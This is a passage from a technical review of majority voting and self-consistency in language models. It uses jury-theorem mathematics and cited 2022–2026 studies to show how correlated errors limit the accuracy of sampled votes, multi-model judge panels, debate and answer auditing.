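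Two papers provide newer measurements. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed large collections of sampled answers that other researchers had released. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled 64 answers to each of 198 difficult science questions. In the table, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, MATH-500 of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

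| Source | Model | Task | Samples per question | One answer (% right) | Vote (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | PaLM-540B | GSM8K | 40 | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | LaMDA-137B | GSM8K | 40 | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | up to 10,000 | 77 | 87 |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3-70B | GSM8K | up to 10,000 | 93 | 97 |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 64 | 27 | 45 |
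| Bahuguna | Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA Diamond | 64 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| Bahuguna | Llama-3-8B | GPQA Diamond | 64 | 27.3 | 31.3 |

For 2022, "one answer" means the greedy answer, and for 2026 it means an average sampled answer. This matters because random sampling can itself lower accuracy. On a set of algebra questions, the UL2-20B model answered 23.6 per cent correctly with greedy decoding and 19.7 per cent with a single sample. A vote over ten samples reached 25.3 per cent, so most of its gain over a single sample only made up for the accuracy lost to random sampling.

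All the models in the 2026 measurements came out in 2024, and most are small. The figures are therefore more useful for illustrating how voting works than for predicting how much it would help current systems.

### From voters to samples

In the terms of the jury theorems, each sampled answer is a vote, and one question with a fixed prompt and fixed settings is a case. The case accuracy θ is the probability that a sampled answer to that question is right.

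If the program draws each answer separately, the answers to a fixed question are independent because none can influence another. For questions with two possible answers, Condorcet's formula with θ in place of p gives the exact accuracy of the vote. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, contrast this with panels of different advisers, for which such formulas are only a baseline. Even for one model, the formula can fail if the provider changes the model or its settings between calls. It also fails if the prompt for each new answer includes the earlier ones, as when people vote in sequence and can see the count.

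Bay and Yearick checked whether samples were independent by running Llama-3.2-1B five separate times, generating 256 answers to every MATH-500 problem in each run. If something about a run affected all its answers to a problem, the model's accuracy on that problem would vary between runs more than chance would explain. They estimated a correlation of only 0.0007 from this extra variation.

Repeated samples also fit de Finetti's theorem unusually well. The theorem assumes a group that could grow without end, which is an idealisation for a jury, but a model can always produce another answer. When the right answer is known, θ, the chance that a sample is correct, is easy to measure. With 256 samples, the standard error is at most about three percentage points.

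Across questions, however, the answers are correlated, because some questions are easier for the model than others. As with Ladha's interchangeable voters, the correlation is the variance of θ divided by p(1−p), where p is the average accuracy over all questions. Bay and Yearick found correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 for the two larger Llama models on school and competition mathematics, and about 0.40 for the small one. These correlations are many times higher than those in most of the earlier examples.

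The correlation also shows how much of the variation between right and wrong answers voting can remove. The total variance of a single answer's correctness has two parts:

p(1−p) = average of θ(1−θ) + variance of θ.

The average of θ(1−θ) measures sampling noise, the variation between answers to the same question. The variance of θ measures differences between questions, and ρ is its share of the total variance. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, ρ is 0.47, so sampling noise makes up the other 53 per cent. Voting averages out this noise but does not remove the errors built into the model.

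A correlation of 0.47 limits the effective number of votes to about two. Two independent voters who settle ties by a coin toss are no more accurate than one, yet the majority vote gained ten percentage points. Bay and Yearick use the effective number only to estimate a model's average accuracy on a benchmark, which is the purpose its formula supports. Ten thousand answers to one question add about as much to that estimate as one answer to each of two different questions, so a tester would do better to add questions than to repeat them.

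The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how the model's accuracy varies across questions, as well as on its average. In an example by Sasahara and colleagues, a model answers two-option questions with an average accuracy of 0.7. If each sampled answer has a 0.7 chance of being right on every question, a vote over 14 samples is right with probability 0.938. If that chance is 0.51 on half of the questions and 0.89 on the rest, the vote is right with probability only 0.765.

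Dietrich's objection to Condorcet's theorem applies to self-consistency, because a model with good average accuracy may still be wrong more often than right on a given question.

### The most common answer

As the number of samples grows, the share of each answer approaches the probability that the model gives it, by the law of large numbers. The likeliest answer eventually leads all the others. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* gives a short proof for the right answer and one wrong rival: *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that the probability that the right one gets more votes tends to 1 if it is likelier, to 0 if it is less likely, and to ½ if the two are equally likely. Averaging over questions gives the limit of self-consistency, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. Apart from ties,

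limit of group accuracy = share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one.

With only two possible answers, the more common one has a probability above one half, so this limit is the same as for Ladha's interchangeable voters. Aksu (2026) derives the two-answer version in *Odds Law* as a minimum error rate equal to the share of questions with θ below one half. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) reaches a similar result for voters that may abstain. In a very large group, abstentions stop mattering and accuracy depends only on how deceptive the question is.

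When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority. Suppose each sample has a 35 per cent chance of giving the right answer and just under a 22 per cent chance of giving each of three wrong ones. The vote is then right 42 per cent of the time with five samples and about 92 per cent with 101. A higher probability for the right answer does not guarantee success. If the right answer has a 40 per cent chance and a wrong one has 45, a vote over 101 samples is right only about 29 per cent of the time, and a vote over 1,001 about 4 per cent.

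If there are m possible answers, the most common one has a probability of at least 1/m. The limit therefore lies between the share of questions with θ above one half and the share with θ of at least 1/m. Where it falls in this range depends on whether the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer or give different ones.

*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example with 20 responses, eight of them correct. A vote among nine of them, drawn at random, is right with probability 0.205 if all twelve wrong responses agree and 0.978 if they are all different. The record of which responses were right is the same in both cases, so researchers cannot predict the vote's accuracy from it without also knowing how many responses gave each answer.

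On MATH-500, the small Llama model was right more than half of the time on only 20 per cent of problems, but its vote was right on 45 per cent. So more than half of its correct votes came from problems on which most samples were wrong. The right answer could win with a small share of the samples because the typical problem had many different wrong answers. Bay and Yearick measure this spread as the number of equally common answers that would be just as dispersed. The median was about thirteen.

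Voting added only three or four percentage points on GPQA Diamond, possibly in part because wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are split among only a few options. The comparison is loose because the models and subjects also differ.

How many samples the vote needs depends on the margin γ, the probability of the most common answer minus that of its closest rival. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with n samples and m possible answers, the vote picks the most common answer with a probability of at least

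1 − (m−1) · e^(−nγ²/2).

In the example where the right answer has 35 per cent, γ is about 0.13, and the formula guarantees a probability of 0.99 with about 640 samples, although roughly 220 are enough. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number required, so close questions can need many more samples than the rest.

### More samples can lower accuracy

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the common view that accuracy "improves monotonically with N", the number of samples, with smaller returns after about 40. This fits the 2022 results of Wang and colleagues, who tried 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples and found steady improvement, most of it from the first five or ten.

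*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found exceptions with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In one test, the model classified 500 factual claims as supported, refuted, disputed or lacking evidence. As the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000, the vote's accuracy rose and then fell. On one claim, 67 per cent of answers were right, so more calls helped. On another, only 34 per cent were right and 56 per cent gave the same wrong answer. A bound in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) implies that a vote over 101 samples would get the second claim right at most 6 per cent of the time, and the true figure is closer to 1 per cent.

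Accuracy rises and then falls as votes are added, for the same reason as in the opinion-leader model. Extra votes continue to affect the result longest on close questions, and on most of those the model's most frequent answer may be wrong. If there were only two possible answers, tendency to competence would rule out this fall.

Chen and colleagues calculate the best number of samples for a simple case with two possible answers. A share α of questions has a case accuracy of θ₁, which is above one half, and the rest have θ₂, which is below it. If accuracy rises and then falls, it peaks at about

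2 · log[α(2θ₁−1) / ((1−α)(1−2θ₂))] / log[θ₂(1−θ₂) / (θ₁(1−θ₁))].

The opinion-leader table for p = 0.6 and π = 0.3 also describes a model whose single answers are correct with probability 0.72 on 60 per cent of questions and 0.42 on the rest. For this model, the formula gives 15 as the best number of votes, which is also where accuracy peaks in the table.

Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise as samples are added. If θ is 0.65 on 40 per cent of questions and 0.1 on the rest, a single sample is right with probability 0.320 and a vote over three with probability 0.304. With more samples, accuracy rises towards 0.4. This happens because most of the loss on the questions where θ is 0.1 comes from the first few extra samples, after which accuracy there can't fall much further, while accuracy on the other questions keeps improving for longer. A trial with three samples could therefore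 make voting look useless even though a vote over thirty would help.

In Bahuguna's newer test, a majority vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6 per cent of the GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B, although voting raised average accuracy for both models.

Those results are compatible because voting can gain more on a question than it can lose. Each question has four options, so the right answer can win the vote with a probability only slightly above 25 per cent, and the gain can approach 75 percentage points. When the right answer is not the most common one, its probability is below 50 per cent, so the loss is less than 50 points. The largest gains in the test were 66 and 70 points, and the largest losses were 47 and 46. Many questions count as harmed even though the model almost never answered them correctly without voting.

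For someone who needs the highest average score, the size of the gains and losses therefore matters more than the number of questions that voting harms. But the average gain was unreliable. Bahuguna used 47 questions to form hypotheses and the other 151 to test them. On the 151, voting left Qwen's accuracy unchanged at 31.8 per cent and raised Llama's from 25.2 to 30.5 per cent.

### What agreement among samples shows

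If 38 of 40 samples give the same answer, this shows that the model's distribution of answers is concentrated, so another 40 samples would probably produce the same winner. It does not show that the answer is almost certain to be correct.

Sasahara and colleagues give a formula for the ideal case, in which there are two possible answers and every answer is known to be right with probability p. A majority that leads by d votes is then right with probability

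1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^d).

With p = 0.7 and 14 samples, the majority is right with probability 0.938 before anyone sees the votes. If the vote is eight to six, the probability falls to 0.845. A narrow result is therefore a good reason to trust the majority less, though the majority is still much more likely to be right than wrong.

Some disagreement is normal even when the majority is very reliable. With p = 0.9 and 20 samples, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two samples differ from it about 61 per cent of the time.

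The formula fails if p is the average over many questions with different values of θ. A question with θ = 0.3 produces eight-to-six results as often as one with θ = 0.7, but at θ = 0.3 the wrong side usually wins. The votes alone therefore cannot show whether θ is above or below one half.

For example, let θ be 0.7 on 80 per cent of questions and 0.3 on the rest. An eight-to-six majority is then right with probability 0.71. A unanimous vote of 14 is right with probability 0.80, whereas the formula for p = 0.7 gives more than 0.9999. More votes would not raise that 0.80, as with a unanimous jury that shares its evidence.

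Developers need calibration data to use agreement as a measure of confidence. They can get it by running the same model on similar questions with known answers and recording how often the vote is right at each level of agreement. Wang and colleagues did this on GSM8K and found that accuracy rose with agreement. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain.

Agreement was much less informative on GPQA Diamond. Among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's vote was right only 52.5 per cent of the time and Llama's 28.6 per cent. Llama did better on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna found no explanation for this reversal, and Llama's highest-agreement group contained only 21 of the 151 test questions. Still, the result shows that a developer cannot apply a calibration from school mathematics to graduate science.

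Agreement among samples can still be used to reduce computation. Bahuguna tested a rule that draws eight samples and stops if at least three quarters of them agree, but otherwise votes over 64. Its accuracy was within about 0.1 percentage points of that from always using 64, with 37 per cent fewer samples for Qwen and 29 per cent fewer for Llama. Choosing the best number of samples for each question would have raised accuracy by more than ten points. The rule missed those gains because agreement did not predict which questions voting would lower accuracy on.

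The model's probability for its final answer is no better guide to which sample to trust. Bahuguna compared the probability of the option letter that Qwen chose with that of the next likeliest letter. Even among samples that disagreed with the winning answer, the chosen letter was more than 20,000 times as likely as the next in at least three quarters of cases. The model's reasoning has usually settled the choice before it writes the letter, so the randomness lies in the reasoning. Within a single question, right answers did not have larger margins than wrong ones. This finding comes from one model, since an attempt to repeat it on a second produced no usable comparison.

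### Shared weights are not a leader

The opinion-leader model gives the right arithmetic for some sets of questions, but it suggests a remedy that does not work for language models. Voters can stop copying a mistaken leader and rely on their private judgements, and if enough of them do so, the majority recovers. Sampled answers from a language model cannot be separated from their shared source in this way, because every answer is generated using the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine every probability.

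An additional juror may have noticed something the others missed, but another sample from the same model only slightly improves the estimate of how that model distributes its answers. It adds no evidence about the question, and a developer who could read the distribution directly would have no reason to sample.

Raising the temperature makes samples more varied but does not give the voters independent knowledge. If the answer is a single token, a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the most common answer stays the same. With step-by-step reasoning, the order can change, because each answer's probability is a sum over the many lines of reasoning that lead to it. Bay and Yearick describe an experiment to test whether more varied sampling raises the limit, but they have not run it.

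Even when the vote fails, the right answer is often among the samples. For the small Llama model, at least one of 256 samples was right on 88 per cent of MATH-500 problems, while the majority vote was right on 45 per cent. Using these right answers requires a way to distinguish them from the wrong ones.

Aksu calculates that a fallible check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which it accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. On the claim where 34 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers were right and 56 per cent shared one error, suppose a check accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. About 67 per cent of the accepted answers are then right, and a majority vote over them would tend to succeed.

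This calculation assumes that the check is equally good at catching every wrong answer. A model that checks its own work may accept the error it makes most often. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 filter its answers before the vote, and accuracy on the factual claims again rose and then fell as the number of calls increased. A test suite for code or a program that verifies mathematical proofs is less likely to share the model's mistakes, but most questions have no such check.

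## Votes across prompts, personas and different models (2024 to 2026)

Sampling one model more times with the same prompt can only make the vote settle on that model's most common answer. To change which answer is most common, a developer can reword the prompt, assign roles to copies of the model, let the copies discuss, or add other models. How much this helps depends on how often the new votes are wrong on the same questions as the original ones.

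### Different prompts and roles

A large vote spread over many wordings of a question settles on the answer with the highest average probability across them. Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly 70 per cent of the time under half of the wordings and 40 per cent of the time under the rest. A large vote using one randomly chosen wording is right half of the time, but a large vote across all the wordings is almost always right, because the average is 55 per cent. If the figures were 60 and 30 per cent, the average would be 45 per cent and the same vote would almost always be wrong. Varying the prompt therefore removes errors that depend on the wording, but not errors the model makes under most wordings.

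Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried several prompts on a panel of nine models. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39 with the original prompt. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options or raising the temperature left it between 0.39 and 0.40, while asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 0.46. These tests changed the prompt for all nine models at once, so they show that the correlation between models is not specific to one wording, but they do not measure how strongly one model's votes are correlated across different wordings.

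Kohli also did not test personas, such as asking one copy to answer as a sceptic and another as a lawyer, although the paper suggests that they might change the correlation. A persona changes the prompt but not the weights, so the same averaging applies. Using different personas helps only if the errors differ between roles and the right answer gets the most votes on average.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, provide indirect evidence about varied prompts. They ran teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B on difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), arithmetic problems with large numbers (GSM-Hard) and GPQA Diamond. Each copy answered alone, then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition it saw the other copies' answers, and in the self-correction condition it saw only its own. In the placebo condition it saw answers to unrelated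 questions, similar in length to the debate answers.

They measured variety as the number of equally common answers that would be as varied as the team's. They then fitted the formula for the effective number of votes, but let the correlation fall with team size N as cN^(−β). If β is zero, the effective number cannot exceed 1/c. The table gives the effective number of answers for 30 copies, calculated from the fitted values. The debating team in the last column has equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models.

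| Task | Repeated sampling | Self-correction | Unrelated text | Debate | Debate, three model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GSM-Hard | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Reading unrelated text made the answers more varied than self-correction did, so changing what a model reads can diversify its votes somewhat. But varied answers are not necessarily independent, since copies that all fail on a GSM-Hard problem can give many different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured whether copies were right and wrong on the same problems, the effective number of independent copies on GSM-Hard levelled off as the team grew, whatever the copies had read.

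### Copies that discuss

Debate removed most of the variety on GSM-Hard. Agreement rose from 0.51 before the debate to 0.78 after it, on a scale where 1 means all copies give the same answer. Individual copies changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong, a net improvement of about eight percentage points. As with the expert in Edinburgh, individual votes became more accurate but also more correlated.

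Debating teams were no more accurate than teams whose members only reconsidered their own answers. Accuracy on GSM-Hard rose from about 10 per cent for a single copy to about 26 per cent with debate and 28 per cent with self-correction. On all three tasks, a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than five points between the two methods. The benefit of debate in these teams therefore seems to come from answering again. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens per effective copy.

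The paper also models how agreement spreads. Suppose each copy sees k others in each of τ rounds, and each of them who holds the most common answer has a probability α of persuading a dissenter. If agreement starts at a, it becomes approximately

1 − (1−a)(1−α)^(kτ).

Only the product kτ matters, so two contacts over six rounds should have the same effect as four contacts over three. If a = 0.5 and α = 0.05, agreement should rise to 0.73 either way. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, these two schedules produced agreement between 0.66 and 0.69. The match was looser when debates lasted only one round. By this formula, limiting how many colleagues each copy sees will not preserve much independence if the debate then runs longer.

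### Nine judges from seven families

Using a panel of different models changes the weights as well as the prompt. Developers often hope that such panels will reliably judge text or other models' answers. Kohli's panel combined nine models from seven companies, all released in 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

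The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences from a collection called MNLI. Each judge decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as the correct answer. Recording each judge's errors as ones and correct answers as zeros gave 36 pairwise correlations, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. With the average of 0.391, the formula gives

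9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

A calculation that allows for unequal correlations gave 2.16 effective votes. Five judges already provide 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

Because the effective number describes the spread of the vote share, Kohli also used a simulation to estimate the loss of accuracy directly. Kohli first estimated each judge's probability of giving each label when a particular label was correct, separately for three levels of disagreement among the human annotators. The simulation used these probabilities to draw the nine judges' votes independently, 10,000 times for each item, and recorded how often the majority was right.

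| Test | Effective votes | Panel majority (% right) | Best judge (% right) | Simulated independent panel (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

SNLI has the same format as MNLI. In AlphaNLI, judges choose which of two explanations fits a story, and in RewardBench, which of two replies is better. The panel fell between 7 and 22 percentage points short of the simulation, and on three of the tests it was less accurate than its best member. There was still a Condorcet effect, since the average judge was right on 67.5 per cent of the MNLI items and the panel's vote was 4.5 points more accurate.

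On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If judges with the same accuracies had made independent errors, the expected counts would be about 29 and fewer than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9 per cent of them, compared with about 0.02 per cent if errors were independent.

Including only one judge per company did not solve the problem of correlated votes. The correlation between models from the same company was only 0.047 higher than between models from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all of models from different companies. Removing any one of six judges made the majority more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

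### Agreement on wrong answers

The correlation between errors does not reflect which wrong answer each model gives. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that when there are more than two options, voting can succeed despite substantial correlation if the errors are spread across different wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models, every question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. The models' errors matched 60 per cent of the time. The other leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, had 349 models, and most of its questions had ten options. Random errors would have matched 13 per cent of the time, but the models'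 errors matched 42 per cent of the time.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. In the study's regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure rises to about 74 per cent. Being from the same company adds only about two percentage points. This suggests that a developer who picks the best available models for a panel also picks models that make many of the same mistakes.

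Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, two models that are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions would agree on 65.3 per cent if they answered independently and chose at random among the wrong options when they erred. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

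Shared errors also weaken a model's ability to check another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for those models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

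In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on a benchmark of 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. This figure is hard to compare with the 60 per cent on Helm, because it may be the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, in which case a question that only one model got wrong counts as 100 per cent.

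Shared successes are easier to interpret. All 15 models answered the same 95 questions correctly. If each model had kept its own accuracy but erred independently, all 15 would have been right on about three questions.

A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, almost ten points above the average model's 74.6 per cent. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5 per cent. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true only in comparison with the best models. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote of independent voters with the same accuracies would have been right on at least 98 per cent.

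### Hard questions or shared training

Models may fail together because a question is hard or because they learned the same mistake in training. Telling these causes apart requires information beyond the correlation itself. For Ladha's interchangeable voters, all correlation comes from differences in accuracy from case to case. If a question's difficulty means the share of models that get it wrong, difficulty explains all the correlation by definition.

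Kohli used disagreement among people as an outside measure of difficulty. Shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement kept the effect of this kind of difficulty but broke any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so this kind of difficulty explained little of it. Allowing for three levels of human disagreement explained only 7 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges on MNLI, and ten levels explained 13.5 per cent.

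Some of the remaining correlation reflects a shared bias. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their errors were reports of a contradiction that most people did not see. But the remaining correlation does not measure shared training alone, because a sentence that people find easy can still be hard for every model.

Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favours the humans because the simulated annotators came from the same pool that defined the correct answers, so a large enough group of them could never be wrong.

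Kim and colleagues looked for effects of shared training by comparing pairs of models. A tempting wrong option can mislead any pair, so it does not explain why some pairs agree more than others. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement on wrong answers, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Together these are less than half of the 30 points by which average agreement exceeded chance. Tempting wrong options may account for the rest, but so may training data that all companies use, which a comparison between companies cannot detect.

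The finding that better models share more errors is also ambiguous. Accurate models fail mainly on the questions with the most tempting wrong options. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. Goel and colleagues' measure doesn't remove this problem, because it adjusts for the models' accuracies but not for which questions are hard.

In the Colombian test, Manrique and colleagues inspected the hardest questions individually. Some referred to a document that the models had not received, one concerned a court ruling from after their training, and one had an inconsistent answer option. These failures would occur even if the models had nothing in common. They also found that models of similar ability gave similar answers, whichever company had made them. But they compared all answers, including correct ones, and two independent models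 that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on at least 81 per cent of questions.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, asked 28 models to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. They measured error correlations separately for cases where approval was right and cases where it was wrong. After adjusting for ability and type of task, they found no clear extra correlation between models of the same family in cases where approval was wrong.

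### When a mixed panel helps

Votes from different models are still less correlated than repeated votes from one model. Li and Hai assume that a model gives each case a hidden score, partly shared with other models and partly its own, and approves the case if the score passes a cutoff. They report correlations between these scores, and these correlations are higher than those between errors. The median was 1.00 for repeated samples from one model, and the average was about 0.59 for openly available models from different families. If each model is right 80 per cent of the time, a score correlation of 0.59 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.36, close to Kohli's figures.

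If all models have accuracy p and score correlation r, the accuracy of a very large committee approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √r),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For p = 0.8 and r = 0.59 this is about 0.86. An unlimited mixed committee would thus gain six points over a single model, while repeated samples with r = 1 would gain nothing. Across the range of correlations that Li and Hai measured between families, the limit lies between about 0.82 and 0.96.

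Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed teams also gave more varied answers than debating copies of one model, as the table above shows. The paper describes mixing architectures as the only tested way to raise the ceiling on variety, but by its estimates, unrelated text raised variety slightly more than mixing did on GPQA Diamond and much more on GSM-Hard. Mixed teams had a higher ceiling than uniform ones, but their variety still stopped growing as teams got larger.

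These gains are over a typical member, and a mixed panel beats its best member much less often. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), the vote of three models was more accurate than the strongest of them in only about 10 per cent of possible trios, although every trio had at least one weaker member that was sometimes right where the strongest was wrong.

A panel can do worse than its best member even when all votes are independent, because weaker voters can outvote a stronger one, as in the earlier example with competences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Such a result therefore does not prove that errors are correlated. A mixed panel is most promising when its members are about equally accurate, or when the developer does not know which is best. Kohli notes that earlier work in favour of panels compared them with the average judge, which makes a panel look better than a comparison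 with the best judge would.

### Thresholds and weights

Simple majority treats all errors as equally costly and all votes as equally informative. If correct answers to past cases are available, a developer can choose a better rule. Li and Hai choose how many of n models must approve a case before the group accepts it. Their measure of loss is

P(reject a good case) + κ · P(accept a bad case),

where κ is larger if bad cases are more common or more costly to accept.

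Suppose five models each approve 80 per cent of good cases and 25 per cent of bad ones, and κ = 4. The table gives the loss in two cases, one where their votes are independent and one where their hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5.

| Approvals required | Loss, independent votes | Loss, correlated votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

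A developer who wrongly assumed independence would require four approvals, but requiring all five is better when votes are correlated. Taking the costs into account reduces the loss from 0.95 under simple majority to 0.68, and also allowing for correlation reduces it only to 0.64.

The experiment had a similar result. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes, estimated error rates and correlations on half of the cases in each task, and tested the chosen thresholds on the other half. The loss, averaged over values of κ from 0.25 to 4 and multiplied by 100, was 60.25 with simple majority, 52.50 with thresholds that assumed independence and 50.77 with thresholds that used the measured correlations. Modelling dependence therefore accounted for only 18 per cent of the total reduction, although it changed the threshold in 41 per cent of cases. The method needed about 200 labelled cases per task, with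 a vote from every model on each. Both halves came from the same benchmarks, so the thresholds might work less well on new kinds of cases.

Unequal weights helped Kohli's panel very little. Weighting judges by their accuracy on 800 labelled items raised the majority's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on MNLI and not at all on the other three tests. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement alone, so it needs no labels. Its effect ranged from a loss of 1.3 points on MNLI to a gain of 0.8 on AlphaNLI. Such a method can overestimate the reliability of judges who share errors, because they agree with each other.

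Weights based on the correlations themselves were unstable. They closed 1.4 points, or about a fifth, of the gap to the simulated independent panel on RewardBench, but did worse than simple majority on AlphaNLI. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes filtering judges' votes according to their shared errors, which also requires a calibration set with trusted labels.

The effective number of votes describes an equally weighted panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains that the formula concerns the average of standardised errors. The effective number therefore does not limit accuracy in the way suggested by Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from about two effective ones. Giving all the weight to the best judge leaves only one vote, but would have beaten the majority by 6.5 points on SNLI and 2.8 on RewardBench. Kohli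 identified the best judge on the same 1,000 items used to measure its accuracy, which slightly exaggerates the advantage. Still, when labels are available and one model is clearly better than the rest, using them to select that model alone may be the best use of the labels.

### Auditing the reasoning

Thresholds and weights use only the models' final answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) also use the reasoning steps behind those answers. Their program, AgentAuditor, splits each response into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, so the responses form a tree. Where the reasoning diverges, another model, the auditor, compares the next few steps of each branch and chooses the better-supported branch. Ten responses with the same mistake form one branch, which the auditor judges mainly on its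 reasoning.

In one arithmetic problem about pizzas, one line of reasoning mixed up the quantities for different pizza sizes, and another added a person the problem did not mention. Comparing the steps revealed both mistakes, and the program chose the correct answer even though it was in the minority.

Yang and colleagues tested the program on four systems in which copies of a model work together, with three copies in each by default. Averaged over four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, it was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote on the same responses. When the majority was wrong on GSM8K but a minority was right, it chose the right answer 65 per cent of the time. It kept the right answer 97 per cent of the time when the majority was right. At these rates, auditing improves accuracy if correct minorities are at least 4 per cent as common as correct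 majorities.

An existing model can act as the auditor without further training. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor for the task, using questions with known answers but no labels for individual steps. The training examples came from points where one branch led to the known answer and another did not. Support for the correct branch varied across the examples, so that the auditor could not learn simply to follow the majority.

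The gain was smaller for stronger models. On GSM8K, auditing added 3.3 to 4.1 points for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose majority vote was already right about 93 per cent of the time. Auditing cannot recover an answer that no copy has given. If all copies make the same mistake in the same way, the tree has no second branch to compare.
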